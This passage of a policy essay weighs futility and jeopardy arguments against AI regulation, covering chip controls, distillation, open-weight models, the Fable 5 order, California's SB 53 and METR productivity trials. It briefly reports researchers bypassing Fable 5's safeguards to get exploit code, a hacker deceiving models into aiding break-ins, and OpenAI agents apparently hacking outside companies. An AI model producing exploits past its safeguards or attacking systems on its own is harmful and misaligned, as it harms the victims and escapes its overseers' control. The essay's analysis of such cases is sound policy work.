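A comparison of two sites can't establish how much computing power a whole country can use, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Forkast, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, also reportedly obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. These routes raise the offset, perhaps by a lot, but the continuing shortage suggests it is still below 1.

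That shortage affected Moonshot in July 2026, when it launched a model called Kimi K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers within three days. Demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said that it "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

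Chinese models are nevertheless much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Someone who accepts the futility thesis can fairly ask what the chip controls have achieved if the gap is only three months.

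Part of the answer may be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a way around chip controls because the copier benefits from computing that somebody else paid for. Gordon reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and four other Chinese developers of doing this illicitly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, alleged more specifically that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Moonshot didn't respond to Forkast's questions about this.

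If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they are less able to build what the United States forbids, since nobody can distill a model that doesn't exist. A slowdown by American companies would then slow their rivals too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's method gives three months in December. Chinese developers seem to be following at a fairly steady distance, which fits heavy reliance on distillation, although independent research progressing at the same speed could also produce a steady gap.

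A better test of the futility thesis may be coming. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, and Parekh portrayed the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. Growth of that size would count against the thesis, unless it happened because American developers sped up. If all three routes do close and the gap stays at three months, the thesis will look much stronger.

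Rivals may also hold back by choice. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from the model's training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the published version could write working attacks for 81 percent of the flaws in an internal test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material included. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro is still better at writing such attacks than K3 was.

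Moonshot explained that it didn't want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer that kept to this principle would have to wait longer if American companies released their models later. Nobody can make Moonshot keep to it, but critics who say that rivals will always build whatever they can are assuming that such principles don't affect what developers do.

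### Models that nobody can take back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. No government can collect all the copies, and the developer can't enforce safeguards on them. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports. A later version, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

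This makes it futile to try to recall an ability that is already public, but a rule about the next closed model may cover abilities that are not yet public. How much such a rule can achieve depends partly on how long open-weight developers take to catch up, which varies with the ability. Raschka's figure of three months is for general ability, while Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

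The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka's figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between open-weight models and the most capable ones in existence is probably larger. In the example of the criminals and defenders, the difference between a three-month and a six-month delay was worth $2.4 billion, so anyone who calls a restriction futile should specify which gap they mean.

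Running a large model also takes equipment. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so most users will need to rent computers from a provider that could, in principle, watch for misuse. But this obstacle doesn't last either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

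Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made the futility argument explicitly, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He described a low-skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who had used two older American models to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models he had permission, and they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thought the same man could now do this with an open-weight model on his own machine, and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

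Uren's plan to secure a country's computers is a good response to attacks that open-weight models already make easy. But that work takes time, so delaying the spread of stronger models would help the plan.

In the same newsletter, Uren defended police operations against criminal networks, even though the networks often recover within months. Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malicious software, reappeared five months after police disrupted it. He thought such operations were still worthwhile because criminals lose time and money rebuilding and stop trusting one another, and he compared the work to mowing a lawn. AI differs in that nobody can unpublish a model, whereas police can disrupt a network again after it recovers. But each new, more capable model gives governments another chance to delay something, so Uren's defence of temporary gains applies to AI too.

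### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted organizations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to help them defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

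The government lifted the order on 30 June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the two episodes had revived the debate about how far governments can go before they slow innovation or lose ground to foreign rivals.

The order was meant to keep foreigners from using two American models, not to stop a Chinese company from building one, and it had ended more than two weeks before Moonshot announced K3. This sequence therefore doesn't prove futility, even though a Chinese company gave away a powerful model weeks after the United States had restricted access to its own. Gordon added that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

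K3 wasn't as good as Fable 5 either. It generally scored lower in Moonshot's own tests, and by Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. It was therefore roughly equal to a model from late April, more than six weeks older than Fable 5. Open-weight models had passed Fable 5's score by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

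Judging whether the order affected K3 at all would require knowing when K3 would have appeared without it. Eighteen days without access to an American model probably made little difference. If Kratsios is right about distillation, though, the order may have slowed Moonshot slightly, because Fable 5 was offline for about half of the five weeks between its release and K3's launch.

Anthropic's account of what prompted the order is better evidence of futility. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. One of them was the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so shutting down Fable 5 didn't keep this particular ability from anyone.

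Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to make that argument, and the argument covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If somebody had found a way to reach those abilities through Fable 5, blocking that route could have mattered a great deal.

The order did change some things. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments like these. But the order also kept Mythos 5 from the organizations that were using it for defence,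 some for two weeks and others for longer, so the people who could have made the best use of a delay lost time.

### A record month after a limit

A rule can also look futile because the problem keeps growing after the rule takes effect. Suppose a website where scientists post their papers is receiving more and more thin ones written with AI, so it limits each person to two submissions a month. Submissions still rise, from 40,000 in the month before the limit to a record 42,000 in the month after.

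The record doesn't prove that the limit was futile, because submissions might have risen even more without it. If they had been growing by 3 percent a month, there would have been about 41,200 without the limit. The actual number was 800 higher, which gives no evidence that the limit worked, but monthly growth varies too much for a difference of 800 to show that it failed. If submissions would otherwise have reached 44,000, the limit prevented 2,000 that month.

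The total is also a poor measure of this rule's effect, because the rule affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. If they are a small minority, the limit could stop all their extra papers and hardly change the total. It would be more informative to compare their submissions before and after the limit with everybody else's, and to check whether their co-authors had started submitting for them. Even that wouldn't show whether the remaining papers were more substantial.

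A national AI policy usually has no comparison group, unlike the website, which has many submitters to compare. A problem would still grow if a policy prevented half of its growth, so the growth that critics often point to after a government acts doesn't by itself show that the policy failed.

### Laws that arrive too late

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei described a "mismatch in timescale" between AI, which he says improves exponentially, and legislation, which moves far more slowly. Amodei concluded that governments should start now, though someone could instead conclude from the same mismatch that there is no point in legislating. He wants independent experts to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government to be able to block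 dangerous ones. The Fudan article points out that such rules would suit Anthropic, which already does much of this testing, and would be harder on smaller companies.

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it covers. A fixed threshold for computing power may soon miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. A law that requires testing but lets experts choose the tests should last longer. Rules about hardware can last longer still, since a country can't quickly build an advanced chip industry. The United States introduced its main controls on AI chips in 2022, and four years later Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about the resulting shortage "all the time".

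Governments can also act quickly when they want to. The order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic couldn't obey the order without also cutting off its American customers. A procedure prepared in advance would make a fast decision less clumsy, which is another reason to legislate before the danger is clear.

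### The claim that AI is inevitable

The broadest futility claim is that nobody can change the course of AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that a new "common sense" makes the technology's current path appear inevitable and regulation unnecessary. In its view, companies and governments have promoted this idea, and people can still contest it.

Somebody may well eventually build AI that can do most human work, whatever any one government does. But it wouldn't follow that this must happen by 2030, with weak safeguards, or under the control of a few companies, and most AI policy is about those details. The chip controls have already affected who can build the largest systems and how many customers they can serve, so at least some of the details depend on political decisions.

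The AI Now Institute also describes the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. Much of the industry opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Companies don't usually fight hard against a law they expect to change nothing. Their opposition is good evidence that they expected the bill to burden them, but not that it would have made anybody safer, because a rule can burden companies without improving safety.

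The belief that AI cannot be controlled can also be self-fulfilling. Legislators who think regulation is hopeless won't pass any, and AI will then develop without it, as they predicted. The claim that rivals will build it anyway can be self-fulfilling too. If American and Chinese officials each refuse to limit a dangerous kind of AI because they expect the other side to build it, both sides will build it. Both forecasts will then be correct, even if each government would have accepted a limit that also bound the other.

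## The argument that AI rules endanger something more valuable

A rule that makes AI safer can still be a mistake if it does too much harm elsewhere. Critics who make this jeopardy argument think AI rules could endanger useful new products, the American lead over China, or competition between companies. Barnett similarly fears that enforcing a long pause would require a police state. Some critics of the AI industry also make a jeopardy argument when they say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today.

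Anyone who makes a jeopardy argument against a rule has to show that the rule would cause the loss and that the loss would matter more than the added safety.

### Relying on existing law

New rules may be unnecessary if old ones already cover AI. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that they usually do, and that laws written for a particular technology tend to do damage. The argument has five steps:

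1. People greet a new technology with wonder, then come to fear it, and then legislate in a hurry.
2. Legislators can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it.
3. The best-organized companies influence the rules, which then protect them from newcomers.
4. Agencies are slow to update rules, so mistakes last.
5. General laws on fraud, negligence and contracts already cover most harms, and judges adapt them case by case.

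Writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, Chisholm (2026) makes a similar case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Canada needed no special AI law to reach that result. Chisholm also thinks regulators have lopsided incentives. If an agency approves a drug that kills somebody, it faces hearings and headlines, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a drug it delayed.

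That is a good reason to expect some rules to be too strict. But lawsuits only deter a company from harm it could afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Fear of being sued would therefore lead it to spend at most $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of expected damage. Victims also have to prove what the company did wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence.

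Chisholm accepts that some dangers may need a rule before anyone gets hurt, as long as legislators name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the rule to the danger. A narrow law about catastrophes could pass that test. Chisholm's list of technologies that once caused alarm is also less reassuring than it seems, because it includes cars and aeroplanes, which governments went on to regulate heavily. The evidence on seat belts suggests that some of those rules saved a lot of lives.

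### What happened to apps after the GDPR

The most detailed evidence that technology law suppresses new products concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Before the law, about 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter. Around the time it took effect, 600,000 disappeared in one quarter, and the total number of apps soon fell by about a third. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 percent.

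The apps that left had only about 3 percent of total use, so their loss did little harm in itself. On average, people had used each of them about a fifteenth as much as an app that stayed. The missing new apps could matter more, because some might have become popular.

Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the fall in the number of new apps with the fall in their use. Total use of new apps fell by 45 percent relative to the size of the market, almost as much as the number of new apps, so the lost apps would apparently have been about as popular as the ones developers launched. If developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, the law would mostly have discouraged the failures, and total use would hardly have changed. From these results, the researchers estimated that consumers would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run.

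All of this depends on whether the GDPR caused the falls. Comparing European developers with others doesn't settle the question, because 42 percent of European apps disappeared in the following year, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had affected developers everywhere, since it applies to any company that handles Europeans' data. But the figures would look the same if something unrelated to the law had removed apps worldwide.

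Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed the apps. In December 2017 it announced that it would remove outdated apps, for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, with more than 116,000 disappearing in a single day. The number in Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, didn't fall in the same way.

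The Oxford reply greatly weakens the claim about disappearing apps. Janßen and colleagues pointed out that apps asking for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave, and that the apps that left had received fewer updates. But Google was also removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so its removals could also explain both patterns.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's cleanup had no effect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably prevented some new apps, but the fall began before the law took effect, and some of the decline may have had other causes. The technology think tank ITIF (2022) nevertheless built its summary around the weaker evidence,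 the finding that a third of apps had left because of the GDPR.

The law also had a benefit that the estimate leaves out. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50 to 44 percent, although it had already been falling. Anyone who uses the study to argue against privacy law still has to decide how much that decline matters.

The GDPR covered millions of small developers, so it is a reasonable guide to what might happen if a government put costly duties on every company that adapts an AI model. It is a poor guide to laws that cover only the handful of companies training the most powerful models.

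### The lead over China

American officials often cite China as the reason for keeping rules light. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. When President Trump took office in 2025, he cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI and signed one meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vice President Vance then told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban didn't become law.

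This argument is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Sunstein observes that jeopardy starts to look like perversity when people describe a goal broadly. For example, the claim that an AI rule would mean losing to China is a jeopardy argument if the rule is meant to prevent cyberattacks, but a perversity argument if the rule is meant to protect national security.

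Abiri calls the position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and states it in a strong form, that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. It then needs three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more to security than careless development takes away.

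Against the first, Abiri cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. But the United States still leads by about three months. As Abiri accepts, the value of a lead depends on what a country can do with it. Three months may be worth more now that AI is speeding up AI research.

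On the second assumption, Abiri points to a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. The regulator authorized firms in the scheme 40 percent faster than usual, and they attracted more investment. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases compare slow regulation with faster regulation, so they don't show that a regulated company can move as fast as an unregulated one. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs and burdened small banks most.

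Abiri is more convincing about China, where companies also face rules. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments for public AI services, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. An American company that spends a few weeks on safety paperwork loses little ground to rivals facing delays like that.

How much a rule slows companies depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan needn't delay a release. Amodei now favours a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which would use up most of a three-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might do so if they depend on copying American models.

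The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri argues that a country that drops safety checks gives its rivals dangerous capabilities a few months later and gives its own companies a reason to deploy systems they can't control. This is persuasive against the strong form of the argument, but a more moderate critic would compare the risk each rule removes with the delay it causes. The US government seems to make this comparison. Its order against Fable 5 took a leading American model off the market, so officials will accept some harm to the industry when a danger seems serious enough.

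### Whether rules protect large companies

A safety law can reduce competition because much of the work it requires costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If complying costs $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but 0.4 percent for one that takes in $500 million. Large companies might even welcome such a law because it hurts their smaller rivals more.

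Dickinson gives an example from Mississippi, which made social media companies check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Chisholm makes a similar argument about drones, for which American rules require approvals that Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek more easily than a start-up can.

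Legislators have tried to avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires only developers with at least $500 million in revenue to write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state (MultiState, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold (The Paypers, November 2026). According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois all concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

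With such a threshold, a $2 million cost is at most 0.4 percent of revenue for any company with the full set of duties. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold. Critics therefore have a stronger case that such a law is too weak to change a large company's behaviour than that it will ruin a small one.

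SB 53 may still affect start-ups. A smaller company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold has to publish a transparency report, although a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the report. Fisher Phillips told employers to expect indirect effects beyond the developers that the law regulates. By January 2027, the state must also begin reviewing its definition of a large developer every year, so the definition could change. These are reasons to watch how the law develops, but they support the jeopardy argument much less than the Mississippi case, where a small company had to comply or leave.

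The history of SB 53 suggests that companies influence regulation mainly by weakening it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Late changes also reduced the number of employees the law protects when they report dangers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Dickinson is right, in the third step, that well-organized companies influence the rules, but here they reduced their own burden rather than adding to their rivals'.

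OpenAI has argued on both sides. In March 2025 it told the federal government that state AI laws could impose burdensome requirements and undermine national security. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that in August 2026 the company wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". A company might ask for a stronger law to burden its competitors, to hold them to precautions it already takes, or because it has become more worried. The details of the amendment would be better evidence of its motive than the request. For example, lowering the revenue threshold would fit an attempt to burden competitors, while adding duties only for the largest developers would fit it badly.

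### California's first year with SB 53

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he predicted that California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* described the opposite worry, that rules would drive companies to Texas or another state with fewer rules. It also expressed doubt that publishing safety frameworks would prevent a catastrophe.

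So far the worry about the industry looks exaggerated. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that AI made striking advances in mathematics, coding and other areas in the year after the law passed. Progress might have been faster without the law, but it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and there is no obvious way that would slow them much.

Doubts about whether SB 53 does enough have held up better. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't apply when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in 2026. Agents can do a lot of hacking without reaching the law's thresholds for a critical incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Other kinds of harm count if they result from a "catastrophic risk", which MultiState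 summarizes as injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake. His earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, had been broader. A duty to report the attack wouldn't have prevented it, but would have given officials a formal account of what went wrong. Legislators who narrow a law to protect innovation may lose some of the information they need to judge whether narrowing it was wise.

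It is also unclear how well companies obey the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without risk assessments it had promised to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that these assessments included one on the danger of losing control of a model.

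GovAI describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad policies if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws, which is a good answer to Dickinson's complaint that legislators know too little. However, much of this evidence will stay private. The bill's text, reproduced by Sidley, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Johnson (2025) notes that the state will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027 and won't name the models involved. Officials may learn a good deal from these reports, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether the law is working.

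### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest use-specific duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A July 2026 article in The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Critics of regulation can present the delay as an admission that the duties cost too much, while supporters can blame lobbying.

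The delay by itself doesn't show whether the rule's costs are unbearable or merely unwelcome, because companies have a reason to complain either way. The European Commission did take the complaints seriously. Abiri notes that in April 2025 it asked companies how to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller ones, but that doesn't show how large the burden is. Better evidence would come from comparing the audited spending of companies that had started preparing with the costs they had told legislators to expect.

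The postponement also removes the best chance of soon testing the forecasts of ruinous costs and safer products, because nobody will have to comply with the high-risk duties before December 2027. The duties could instead have applied to large companies first, with their compliance spending made public.

Both sides can find something in the episode that fits Dickinson's account. Legislators had to change their timetable before the duties took effect, which suggests they had misjudged how quickly companies or regulators could be ready. But they did change it, so a mistake in an AI law doesn't have to last, as his fourth step implies. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so the EU was adding some rules while it delayed others.

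### Extinction and present harms

The jeopardy argument about attention is an example of what Sunstein calls the argument from distraction. He was responding to Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had argued that small measures aimed at individuals, such as calorie labels, reduce support for larger reforms such as taxes. The same reasoning appears in AI policy when people say that worrying about human extinction distracts from biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

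Sunstein points out that a smaller reform could make a larger one less likely, make it more likely or have no effect on it. Warnings on cigarette packets, for example, might use up public concern about smoking or prepare people for a higher tax. To find out which, researchers would need to see the same history with and without the warnings. Sunstein finds the evidence that smaller reforms crowd out larger ones extraordinarily weak. A survey suggested that people support a carbon tax less when they can choose a gentler measure, but this doesn't show that any country rejected a carbon tax for that reason. In 2022 the United States passed a major climate law with support from many of those who had favoured the gentler measures.

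Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the argument about AI. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read five news headlines with short introductions, or read nothing. Some saw only stories about AI as a threat to humanity, others only stories about its present harms, and others only stories about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated various harms and benefits of AI.

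The stories about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the argument from distraction were right, the stories should also have lowered people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
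| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these ratings fell, and it rose slightly when the researchers repeated the question with more people. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant, though the fall of 0.42 came very close. People also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

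This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about politics, because survey respondents can rate every harm highly, while parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money. A few headlines may also have less effect than years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but considers the question open for institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

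Sunstein's questions are useful here. A critic should be able to name a rule about bias or disinformation that a legislature would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. California offers a little evidence against the critic's view, because a law that makes developers disclose more about their training data took effect there on the same day as SB 53. In Europe, the postponed high-risk duties deal largely with present harms, but complaints about compliance costs are a more obvious reason for the delay than fear of extinction.

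The two concerns may even support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms would also make humanity safer in the long run. But that won't be true of every measure, and assuming it is would be the mistake Hirschman called the synergy illusion. The two concerns can still compete for resources, since a regulator that can afford only ten investigators has to decide what they should investigate.

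### Whether alarm helps to sell AI

A related charge is that warning about AI's power promotes it, because investors may conclude that a technology that might end the world can also make them rich. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the claim that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy, at the expense of people in poorer countries. This would be a perverse effect, since the people giving the warning would be speeding up what they fear.

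*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the charge into two claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the extra investment distracts people from present harms. The paper questions both. Investment and alarm did rise together, but ChatGPT could have caused both by impressing investors and frightening people who expected AI to improve quickly. More investment also doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms, because more people then use AI and see what goes wrong.

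Neither objection rules out some effect. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its waiting periods, so investors don't always treat talk of danger as bad news. But they may have been responding to something else in the announcement, or relieved that the delays were so short. A better test would be whether investment rises after prominent warnings from people with nothing to sell, in periods when no company has released an impressive new model.

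Even if the effect is real, it doesn't follow that critics should keep quiet. A warning that raises investment by 1 percent but helps to pass a law that prevents a disaster would still be worth giving. The charge has more force against a company that calls its product terrifying and then opposes every proposal to regulate it, because its warnings then create publicity without helping to protect anyone.

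## The same arguments turned against deploying AI

Companies offer AI as a remedy for slow work, loneliness and unsolved scientific problems, and critics raise the same three objections to deploying it that others raise to regulating it. Researchers can test some of these claims directly by giving AI to some people and not to others.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

The best-known evidence of perversity comes from METR, an independent evaluator. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

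The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, but it increased it by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced it by 20 percent.

A tool meant to save time had slowed developers down, which is a perverse effect even by Hirschman's strict definition. But the trial covered only a few experts who knew their projects very well, using models that are now old. METR (2025) thought the more reliable lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI", and suspected that AI might not slow developers down in general.

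METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, gave these results alongside the earlier one:

| Group | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
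| Second experiment, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point to a time saving, though neither rules out zero. Becker and colleagues think the real saving was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to take part.

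Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two. The programmer is unwilling to do those two by hand, so leaves them out of the experiment. The experiment then shows a saving of 5 percent, although AI saves 20 of the 100 hours. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to correct for this using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. It estimated a speed-up of 20 percent, compared with an overall estimate of 6 percent from the raw data.

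The latest experiment avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Nobody worked without AI, but for Fable 5 to be no better than working alone, Opus 4.6 would have to make people take 1.8 times as long as they would unaided. Even the models of early 2025 made people take only 19 percent longer.

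The claim that AI slows programmers down therefore looks out of date, but they may still misjudge its effect. In a survey in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

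### AI companions and loneliness

Mark Zuckerberg has suggested AI companions as an answer to American loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) mentions his suggestion, but its headline makes a perversity claim, that talking to a chatbot will "just make you lonelier".

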